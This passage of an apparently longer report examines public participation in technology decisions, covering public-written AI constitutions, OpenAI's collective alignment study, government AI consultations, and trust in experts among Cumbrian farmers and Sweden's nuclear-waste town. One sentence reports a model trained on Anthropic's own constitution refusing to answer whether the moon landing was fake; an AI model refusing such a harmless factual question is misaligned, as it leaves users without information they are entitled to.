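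The Southaven lawsuit comes closest to affecting a frontier model directly. The turbines power Colossus 2, so an injunction could reduce the electricity available for Grok unless xAI found another supply. The Justice Department's intervention suggests that the government takes that possibility seriously. But the lawsuit can only require xAI to follow air pollution law. Once the plant is fully permitted, neighbours will have no further claim of this kind, regardless of how Grok behaves.

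The evidence so far that local pressure changes how and where companies build is stronger than the evidence that it slows frontier AI. Colossus 2 kept growing through a year of complaints and lawsuits, and Musk expected it to hold about 1.2 million of Nvidia's AI chips by the end of 2026. If enough states adopted limits, a shortage of large sites could delay the training of new models. Developers might use the delay to improve safety, but a limit on electricity would not require them to.

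## When companies and governments ask the public about AI

In November 2026 voters in Upper Sandusky could keep a large data centre out of their city, but they did not vote on how an AI model should behave. Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave, and several governments have invited comments on their AI policies. The organisers of these exercises choose the participants, write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Arnstein would have classed most of these exercises as consultation.

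One way to judge a public consultation is to ask whether the public's answer could have changed a decision the organiser wanted to make. The Cambridge review board of 1976 passes this test, because the council was still undecided and turned the board's advice into law. A consultation can also pass if the organiser rejects what people say, as long as the organiser was open to persuasion when it asked.

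### How 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public more control over technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The researchers came from the two organisations, so they were assessing their own work.

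The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic already used. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, in ordinary language. The model then writes pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method has an advantage over other methods, which rely on the unexplained choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate the principles.

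A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

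The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose that 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group like a statement. About 86 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is much lower:

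0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665

This statement would have failed, because the cut-off was 0.723. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which set the cut-off. They matched the length so that the training would work, and they acknowledge that other cut-offs were possible. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the AI judge.

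*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one with different views. But it does not protect a minority that is too small or scattered to form a group. If 5 per cent of the people in each group reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.9 and enters the constitution.

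### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on giving every side of an issue. It also included principles about making answers easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

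| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Raters' score for helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Raters' score for harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The first three differences are too small to matter. The last score uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant and label the score inconsistently, so it is weak evidence that the public's rules made the model less safe.

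The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, and improved more on disability than on most others. It was also more willing to answer some controversial questions. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined more often to give political opinions.

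These results show that a different constitution changed the model, but not that the model obeyed it. The team had no way to measure how closely either model followed a particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had investigated this by early 2025.

### What reached released models

The instructions told participants that their rules would train an AI chatbot. The rules did train one, but it was a research model, not a product. According to the documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic did add one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

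The participants' answers could therefore add to Claude's rules only if Anthropic agreed, and could not replace them. This is a modest result for 38,252 votes, although one extra principle in a widely used product may affect more people than a whole constitution in an unused model.

The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, wrote a charter before consulting the public. Its 11 principles drew on the country's traditions of direct democracy and privacy. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with the charter, and used it to train the model on controversial subjects. The survey could have exposed an unpopular principle, but it gave residents less opportunity to raise something the developers had not considered than asking them first would have.

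Other researchers doubt that one set of principles can represent everybody. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses an existing dataset of people's preferences about chatbots and concludes that the search for a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". For instance, people openly disagree about how human a chatbot should seem. Huang and colleagues had found fairly little disagreement among their participants. Both findings can be true, because people who agree that an AI should be "respectful" may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. The scoring also removed any statement that divided the two groups, so the constitution would have shown little sign of disagreement even if the participants had disagreed widely.

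### OpenAI asks about particular answers

OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people to judge specific answers. In August 2025, after pilot studies of a similar size, it published *Collective alignment*, a study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

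Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'. Participants agreed with the AI model about 80 per cent of the time.

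That figure is less reassuring than it looks. If it counts how often the AI model and people ranked two answers in the same order, chance would produce 50 per cent. The model had also learned from human preferences in its earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the rulebook. The disagreements, which are more useful to the company, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

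OpenAI looked in two ways for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements. In one, an AI model studied the rankings, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved the match. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted proposals. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed. The proposals then went through internal review.

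One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, reproduces the wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new rule keeps that condition, allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience, and explicitly covers any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI presented this as a clarification of what it already meant.

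The company declined two requests that many participants supported:

- Many wanted ChatGPT to write more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk that campaigns would target individuals on a large scale.
- A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards. The Model Spec at the time barred erotica except in contexts such as science, history, news and creative work, as *SpecEval* (2025) shows.

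LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI adopted and declined.

There is a good case for refusing the first request. A leaflet written for one voter may look harmless to somebody ranking four answers, but a campaign could produce ten million such leaflets. However, OpenAI could have explained this danger to the participants and asked them again. Some might have changed their minds about tailored persuasion, and OpenAI would have learned whether it was overruling a considered opinion or a first impression. The company says it didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and that they judged answers without weighing principles against each other.

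The public's answers could therefore change how OpenAI worded a rule it already accepted, but were much less likely to change the rule itself. OpenAI said that proposals were less likely to succeed the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy. It did publish its reasons for refusing proposals, along with the data. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

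### Three communities that wrote their own rules

CIP later tried letting the participants decide. CIP's *Community Models* describes tools that let any group write a constitution and apply it to a chatbot. Members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and software keeps those with high support in every opinion group. For each question, the chatbot consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before showing it to the user. Because this requires no retraining, a group can change how a chatbot behaves without access to its weights.

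CIP describes the experience of three groups:

- Sri Lankan journalists wanted a chatbot that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples and the country's own data protection law.
- Nigerian influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and respect for different cultures and religions. Their chatbot would suggest local solutions before outside ones.
- Members of the Second Life Project, who are returning to society after long prison sentences, wanted a safe place for questions they could not ask elsewhere.

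All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but the same people often did not use them much afterwards.

CIP's main explanation is that it chose the wrong kind of decision. A journalist who wants local examples can ask ChatGPT for them without her colleagues' approval. A parent cannot change how an AI tutor works when a school district gives it to thousands of pupils, because the district controls it. The same is true when a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first, or a court uses it to manage cases. CIP concludes that shared rules are most useful where a decision applies to a whole group and no individual can opt out.

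This is plausible but untested, because none of the three groups was governing such a system. CIP also gives the simpler explanations that the groups began with abstract values before identifying what existing chatbots did badly, and that there was no good plan for getting the finished chatbots into people's daily routines. If those were the main problems, a school's constitution could fail in the same way. CIP now recommends starting with questions that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for a community, and showing people the improved answers next to the ordinary ones.

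The communities had more control here than the participants in either company's exercise, because CIP let them choose the rules. But their choices did not bind anyone else, and the developers of the underlying models did not have to respond.

### Governments ask for comments

Governments, unlike CIP, make decisions that bind everyone in their country. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public on AI. They chose these countries partly because each had published the comments it received.

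| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with openly available weights | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published responses |

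Even Australia, which did the most to reach the public, received only about one response for every 50,000 people. It held an online town hall for 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings. The timing may also have encouraged responses, because an official inquiry into the "Robodebt" scandal reported during the same period. The government had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments that people did not owe.

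The American request contained 9 main questions and 52 smaller ones, which would discourage people without a policy department. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

To find out whether the replies had any effect, Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents into groups and then looked in official reports and speeches for evidence that officials had used what they heard. They placed each country on a scale, devised by an association of people who run public consultations, that rises from informing the public to letting the public decide. All three governments had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but Aaronson and Moreno judged that none had been responsive.

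The evidence is strongest for Colombia. Its government received 73 responses and published the final plan six days after the consultation closed, which was enough time to read them but hardly enough to rethink a national plan. The final plan had the same structure and content as the draft, with no indication of what had changed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones.

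Six days before the comment period ended in the United States, the official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns". The agency's final report acknowledged the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced it. The report recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, which would have pleased the many anonymous respondents who favoured openness, but the agency might have reached that view without their comments.

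The verdict seems too harsh on Australia. Its government published a response that linked people's concerns to particular measures. After submissions called for specialised oversight, it also set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards, a small decision that the consultation may have influenced. The group's work ended in September 2024. The government announced its larger decision, to create a permanent regulator, only in November 2026, after the Medicare breach, which ministers could not ignore.

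The study's method can detect only influence that officials wrote down. It would miss a comment that changed an official's mind but did not appear in any report. But the people who sent comments could not see such influence either, so they had little reason to take part again.

### Answers that do not fit the form

*Lost in Translation* blames poor publicity, unsuitable materials and officials who don't listen, but Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that even a well-run consultation tends to leave out the most serious objections. An institution has to show that it consulted people, so it records attendance, sorts comments into themes and files compliance reports. A suggestion for better signs on police cameras fits into such a record, but a demand not to install the cameras does not, because the record exists to improve a project the institution has already chosen.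 Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

Pandey and Saxena analysed the language of 22 documents on three American systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a tool that estimates the risk to a child. Officials made the important choices about buying and designing it before they began consulting residents. Detroit held a formal, fully documented public consultation on Project Green Light, a police camera programme, and changed nothing as a result. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned for years against facial recognition in the city, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself when an institution repeatedly invites people to speak and never answers them.

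Oakland, California, did better, with one of the country's strongest laws giving residents a say before the city acquires surveillance technology. But the law makes an exception for urgent circumstances, and the campaigners behind it immediately recognised that officials could use the exception to avoid review.

Documents can show what an institution recorded, but they are weaker evidence of why it acted. The two researchers also chose their cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases cannot show how common it is. They say that Oakland's partial success does not count against their theory, but they don't say what would, which makes the theory harder to test.

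Their criticism fits part of the Anthropic experiment. Among the statements the researchers removed as irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity". This was technically sound, because the model could not report anything and no principle would have enabled it to. But the statement was also evidence of what people expected of the company. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over a school shooting rests on the same expectation. A developer that also kept a list of requests that did not fit its training method might have foreseen such a dispute.

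The questions also ruled out some answers. Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI asked which of four replies was best. Neither invited people to say that a company should wait to build a particular kind of chatbot, or should not build it at all. This was reasonable for research on training, but it means neither exercise can show that the public approved of the product.

Pandey and Saxena doubt that a legal duty to consult would be enough, because an institution can satisfy it by producing more records. They argue that participation worked better when the participants had power of their own. In a Scandinavian project called UTOPIA, workers could influence the design of new technology because their trade unions backed a legal agreement.

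An enforceable right is another form of independent power. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, looked for such rights in North Carolina's rules on the state's own use of AI. One set of rules directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify a family, the family cannot use those rules to challenge it. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may win the public's trust before the public has any protection. North Carolina has set dates for filling the gaps, so people will be able to check whether this happens.

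### Why companies mostly ask their customers

Guidance for AI companies recommends much more outside involvement than most of them seek. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. The documents recommend involving outsiders to share power over decisions, understand how people will use a system, anticipate risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny.

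The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. Standard software development methods already include frequent conversations with customers and users. A company can therefore sincerely believe it involves the people its product affects without ever speaking to the tenants whom landlords use it to screen. Kallina and colleagues found that commercial interests discouraged companies from going further. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners knew how to involve the public but rarely did, partly because of the time and money it takes.

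Most of the survey's participants came from an online recruitment service, and perhaps few or none had worked on frontier models, so the results are a rough guide to the biggest developers. Those developers probably face the same commercial pressure. Garcia and the Raines were parents of users rather than customers, so a product team would not normally measure their satisfaction.

Meg Young, who studies how to make AI more accountable to the public, argues that consulting a random sample of people can dilute the concerns of those most at risk. Her example in *Participatory AI?* (2025) is a set of forums that Meta ran with Stanford University, where thousands of people from around the world discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. She admires the scale but finds the results abstract. Somebody who has never wanted such a relationship has as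 much say as somebody whose relative has suffered from one.

Young would begin with the people a system is most likely to harm. They cannot speak for everybody, but their knowledge often points to a specific change. But somebody has to decide who is most affected, and a company could choose the groups it finds easiest to deal with. A random sample is harder to manipulate. An organiser could use both, letting the most affected people identify problems and a wider sample decide how to weigh one group's needs against another's.

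### What the organisers learned

The organisers reply that developers learn something new even from limited input. CIP's main example is the Second Life Project. Therapists who work for a parole department can tell a parole officer what a client has said, and the officer may be able to send the client back to prison. Common advice such as "talk to your therapist" or "be open with your parole officer" can therefore be dangerous. In its constitution, the group instructed its chatbot always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with the officer. CIP says that a panel of outside experts would probably not have identified this need.

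No such panel examined the question. An experienced defence lawyer might well have raised it, but a developer is unlikely to consult one when deciding how a general chatbot should comfort someone. The principle on disability is stronger evidence because two lists can be compared. Anthropic's staff had written 95 ideas, none specifically on accessibility. About 1,000 members of the public supplied one, and the company then added a related principle to a released model.

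All the company exercises were better at learning what people need than at changing decisions people opposed, which takes more power. A public body that buys AI has a chance to do both. For example, a school district could ask pupils, parents and teachers about an AI tutor before signing a contract, while it can still demand changes, choose another supplier or buy nothing. If it waits until the tutor is in the classroom, it will mostly hear suggestions for improving the tutor.

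## Trust in experts: Cumbrian sheep farmers and a Swedish nuclear-waste town

People who cannot judge a technical claim can still judge whoever makes it. A patient who knows nothing about kidneys, for example, may notice whether a doctor admits mistakes. The Cambridge review board of 1976 could also put one scientist's claims to an opponent. Two communities beside nuclear plants had to decide how far to trust experts. Sheep farmers in Cumbria lost confidence in government scientists within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The Swedish municipality of Östhammar agreed in 2020 to let the nuclear industry bury the country's spent nuclear fuel there, after decades of dealing with the industry.

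### A three-week ban that lasted 26 years

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a radioactive cloud drifted about 4,000 kilometres with almost no rain. Six days after the accident it met thunderstorms over the British uplands, according to *The Golem at Large*. The rain brought radioactive caesium down onto the grass that sheep were eating.

Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a 1992 study by the sociologist Brian Wynne based on long interviews with hill farmers, describes what followed. On 20 June 1986 the agriculture minister banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks. Farmers could accept that, because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely,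 but over a smaller area.

Wynne writes that the restrictions covered more than 4,000 British farms at that point. Lesley Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister, put the original total at 9,800 holdings and over 4 million sheep. The two figures may refer to different dates or reflect different ways of counting farms. In Cumbria the restricted area held about 500 farms at first and 150 three months later.

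Griffiths reported that 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales were still under restrictions in March 2012. The last controls ended on 1 June that year, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. Restrictions that had been forecast to last three weeks had lasted almost 26 years on those farms.

### Clay, peat and caesium

The three-week forecast depended on how the soil would affect the caesium, since nobody expected it to decay that quickly. Caesium-137, the longer-lived form, has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it decays in three weeks. More than half of what fell in 1986 had still not decayed when the controls ended.

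Scientists had studied caesium mostly in alkaline clay soils, where it sticks to the clay and plant roots cannot take it up. Sheep on such land eat the caesium that has landed on the grass and gradually excrete it. The grass that grows back is much cleaner, so their contamination falls quickly.

The Cumbrian fells (hills) have acid, peaty soil. Caesium stays chemically mobile there, so the grass keeps absorbing it through its roots and the sheep eat it again. Scientists had studied this kind of soil before, but only for physical matters such as erosion and how deep the caesium sank, not for whether plants could take it up. They applied the results from clay to the fells without realising that the difference mattered, and the mistake became clear only over the next two years, as contamination stayed high.

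Some ecologists told Wynne after the event that they had known this and had warned the government, but that advisers who thought in terms of physics ignored them. Wynne thinks the question of what officials already knew is extremely complex. If the ecologists remembered correctly, part of the government's problem was which scientists it listened to.

### What the farmers knew

A hill farm has plenty of rough grazing on the open fell but very little good grass in the valley. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures until the lambs' caesium levels fell. One farmer told Wynne that the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that farmers sell lambs in batches so that the rest have more to eat, and that keeping them all would also sacrifice the next year's lambs. An official suggested that levels would fall once the sheep were eating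 imported feed such as straw, but a farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would look at straw.

Farmers also understood how the rules would affect the market. The government began to let them sell contaminated sheep if they marked the animals first. A buyer could move a marked sheep to cleaner land but could not slaughter it until its caesium fell below the limit. The limit in the later version of the scheme, which officials called "Mark and Release", was 1,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram, according to the Food Standards Agency. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to leave the animals' bodies and sold them at a large profit.

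Hill farmers had to choose between selling their sheep at a very low price and keeping them. Scientists still believed that contamination would soon fall, so they advised farmers to wait. Those who did had to find extra feed, and then lost their right to compensation because they had not sold within the set period. They could therefore end up worse off than farmers who ignored the forecast.

The clearest example of officials ignoring the farmers' expertise is a field trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists wanted to know whether spreading it on the grass would reduce contamination, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming over open land and would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead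 and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

Farmers could also watch scientists take measurements. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed a radiation test, but only three failed when the tester checked them again. The second test may have been sound, since a reading is unreliable if the animal jumps about. But the farmer had seen how uncertain the measurements were, even though officials presented the figures with confidence.

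The farmers could have improved the trial and the advice on grazing. But they did not know how caesium behaves in peat, so they could not have corrected the original forecast without an ecologist who knew about upland soils.

### Why the farmers talked about 1957

The Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, stands on the Cumbrian coast near the fells. In 1986 it reprocessed spent fuel and was by far the area's largest employer, with about 5,000 regular staff. In 1957 one of its reactors had caught fire and spread radioactive material over much the same land that Chernobyl's fallout later reached. Local farmers poured away contaminated milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret.

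The restricted area shrank to 150 farms in a crescent near Sellafield, and many farmers concluded that at least some of the caesium had been there before Chernobyl. Government scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of the metal. Caesium-134 has a half-life of about two years (Wynne gives less than one), so it decays much faster than caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield.

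The method was sound, but a sample can contain caesium from several sources, and the scientists had overstated what they knew. They later acknowledged that only about half the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The officials who had cleared Sellafield completely were therefore wrong, as were farmers who believed that all the caesium came from there.

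The farmers had also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken on the fells before 1986. The ministry first referred them to a document with only later figures, and then to earlier figures from the coastal plain. Farmers suspected either that officials were hiding the fell data or that nobody had collected any, although the fire had given officials an obvious reason to take measurements there.

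When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the scientists about Sellafield, many began talking about the 1957 fire. He eventually realised that they were explaining why they would not take these institutions at their word, though at first he thought they had not answered the question. They remembered the secrecy about the fire, and the same experts had just been wrong twice, first about whether Chernobyl would have any effect and then about how long the ban would last. Nobody had admitted either mistake. A farmers' union representative told Wynne, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

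Wynne concludes that the farmers were assessing the people and institutions behind the science, not simply misunderstanding it. He lists the sort of questions they asked, all of which a person can answer without knowing any chemistry: whether earlier predictions had come true, whether scientists paid attention to what other people knew, whether they were open to criticism, who they worked for, and how that organisation had behaved before.

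Few farmers voiced their suspicions in public, and officials could have mistaken their silence for trust. The farmers had relatives, friends and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they needed to believe the plant was safe even as they feared it was not. In a later article, Wynne recalls a farmer whose brother worked there and who knew that blaming the plant could damage relationships he valued.

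Wynne's evidence has limits. He often writes of "many" or "most" farmers without giving numbers, and he interviewed them after the scientists' mistakes had become obvious, when it was easier to remember having doubted them. He also interprets the dispute as a defence of the farmers' "social identity", their sense of themselves as skilled specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that included the study, questions whether this interpretation adds much. The account of the failed forecast and the failed trial does not depend on it.

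### Experts without certificates

Many scholars took Wynne's study as evidence that ordinary people have expertise of their own. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the British sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) object that this blurs an important distinction between laypeople and experts without formal qualifications. They place the farmers in the second group, as specialists in hill sheep whose knowledge was as rare as that of any group of scientists. An accountant in London lacked this knowledge, as did a physicist who had never worked on caesium or sheep.

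Collins and Evans distinguish levels of expertise. People with "contributory" expertise know enough to add something to a field, as the farmers could have done for the bentonite trial. People with "interactional" expertise can hold a useful conversation with specialists but could not do the work themselves. Two groups can combine what they know if at least one has interactional expertise in the other's field. The ministry's scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use the farmers' advice, but seemed unwilling to. In that case, the farmers might have done better with a translator, such as a scientist from the environmental group Greenpeace, or Wynne himself. Gay activists in San Francisco solved a similar problem in the 1980s by learning the language of clinical trials, after which AIDS researchers began to listen to them.

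The farmers also had rights because they owned the sheep, and Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate these rights from the farmers' expertise. In it, a group of London financiers buys the farms just before the Chernobyl accident and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers now have the owners' right to a say in what happens to the sheep, but only the farmers know whether the sheep would thrive behind a fence. An owner can sell that right along with the farm or appoint a solicitor to exercise it, but nobody can hand over a skill in the same way.

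This distinction sometimes counts against public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who still had doubts would never be convinced. Specialists noticed that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and that no rails lay beyond the point of impact to pierce the flask. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge blaze and newspapers called the fuel a failure, although some experts thought that the fire was much less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped. Collins and Evans argue that viewers did not know enough to judge either test,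 and that the interpretation should have been left to specialists, including ones who worked for environmental and safety groups.

### Wynne's answer

Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003) and restated his argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”* (2008). In the later paper he says that his critics had misunderstood him, and that he had never claimed the public knows more than scientists about technical matters. He objected that official bodies decide what an issue is about before anyone else can speak. They define nuclear power or genetically modified crops as a question of risk, then treat anyone with a different concern as ignorant about risk. People may also want to know who will control a technology, who will benefit, and whether its promoters can be relied on.

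Wynne argues that every citizen is qualified to help decide which questions a public inquiry should ask, though not necessarily to answer them. Collins and Evans would leave such wider concerns to politics, but Wynne thinks science and politics cannot be separated so neatly, because the choice of what to study is often a political one that officials present as science.

The two sides would agree about much of what went wrong in Cumbria. Both would have asked the farmers about the bentonite trial and left the measurement of caesium ratios to trained people. They would disagree about who should have helped decide, before any measurements, whether to investigate older contamination from Sellafield. On Collins and Evans's account, people with relevant experience should have a voice in technical work as early as possible, and everyone else should be heard on what to do with the results. A shopkeeper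 near Sellafield would have no part in the technical work. On Wynne's account, she should be heard from the very start, because she has as much right as a ministry official to say that the inquiry should cover the plant as well as Chernobyl.

Neither position is complete. Collins and Evans admit they have little to say about how to decide which kinds of experience count, and in 1986 the ministry would probably have said that sheep farming was irrelevant to radiation science. Wynne wants institutions to negotiate with people who raise different concerns and to give reasons when they exclude a concern, but he does not explain how to end the negotiation when a decision is urgent. The two approaches can be combined by having a wide group discuss which questions matter and a smaller group, with or without formal qualifications, answer the technical ones. Sweden's nuclear-waste law already worked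 somewhat like this.

### A municipality that could say no

Östhammar, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm, is home to the Forsmark nuclear power station. A repository for shorter-lived radioactive waste opened there in 1988. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), owned by the nuclear industry, wanted to build a second one for spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. SKB planned to seal about 12,000 tonnes of it in more than 6,000 copper canisters, surround them with bentonite (the mineral British scientists had spread on the fells) and bury them in 1.9-billion-year-old granite.

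SKB investigated the site for five years, drilling 25 deep boreholes and producing about 800 scientific reports. It chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for a permit in 2011, according to NucNet's *Municipality Approves Repository Plans Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead* (2020). A plant to put the fuel into canisters would stand in Oskarshamn, another municipality with a nuclear power station.

Few residents could have assessed 800 reports, but the law did not require them to. Slides published by the European Economic and Social Committee (2024) set out the procedure. A court examined the plan under environmental law, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority examined it under nuclear law, and both advised the government, which made the final decision. Separately, the municipality could approve or veto the plan, though Swedish law lets the government override a veto in exceptional cases, when a project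 is vital to the country and there is no better site. The veto still gave SKB a strong reason to persuade the council and not simply inform it.

Östhammar also had its own people to study the plans. The slides show a unit of civil servants and a special committee that dealt only with the repository. Swedish nuclear companies pay fees into a state-run fund for nuclear waste, and the municipality used money from it to pay staff, hire outside consultants and inform residents. Environmental organisations also received public money, including MKG, which has criticised the project for years. The industry therefore paid for much of the examination of its own proposal, but it did not choose the examiners or control what they said.

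### The court's doubts about copper

SKB chose copper for the canisters because it should corrode extremely slowly in oxygen-free groundwater. Some Swedish researchers argued that the canisters could corrode and fail much sooner than SKB expected. In January 2018 the two official examiners gave the government different advice. The radiation authority recommended approval, but the environmental court said that SKB had not yet given enough evidence that the canisters would last, and asked for more on several forms of corrosion.

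This was valuable to a council that could not test copper itself. Councillors learned from a public body, not just from campaigners, exactly what serious question remained unanswered. SKB had to respond with further evidence, which it submitted the following year. In Cumbria, by contrast, one ministry had made the forecast, defended it and held the data that might have shown it was wrong.

Oskarshamn's council agreed to the canister plant in June 2018, according to a summary by Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council. On 13 October 2020, Östhammar's council voted for a final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark. NucNet reported 38 votes in favour, seven against and three abstentions. The municipality's statement, *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark*, called the decision "a clear yes" and said that the municipality had set out its reasons.

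MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* reports that some councillors asked why the council was in such a hurry to vote. Reviewers had not finished assessing the results of LOT, an experiment in which SKB had kept heated copper in bentonite underground for about 20 years, and the government had not yet formally asked the municipality for its answer. MKG opposed the plan, so it had reason to stress these objections, but they were reasonable. A council with a veto loses most of its influence once it says yes, and waiting another few months would have made little difference after so many years.

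In January 2022 the government approved the repository. The Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) says the application met the requirements of both laws. The court would then set detailed conditions, and the radiation authority would review the work step by step, so outside scrutiny would continue after the municipality had given up its veto.

### Whether jobs explain the consent

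Critics say that Östhammar agreed because it depended on the nuclear industry. Forsmark provided many of the best jobs in the area, and the repository would bring more. Both municipalities that accepted part of the project already had nuclear power stations. Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities without one, voted in referendums in the 1990s against letting SKB continue its investigations there.

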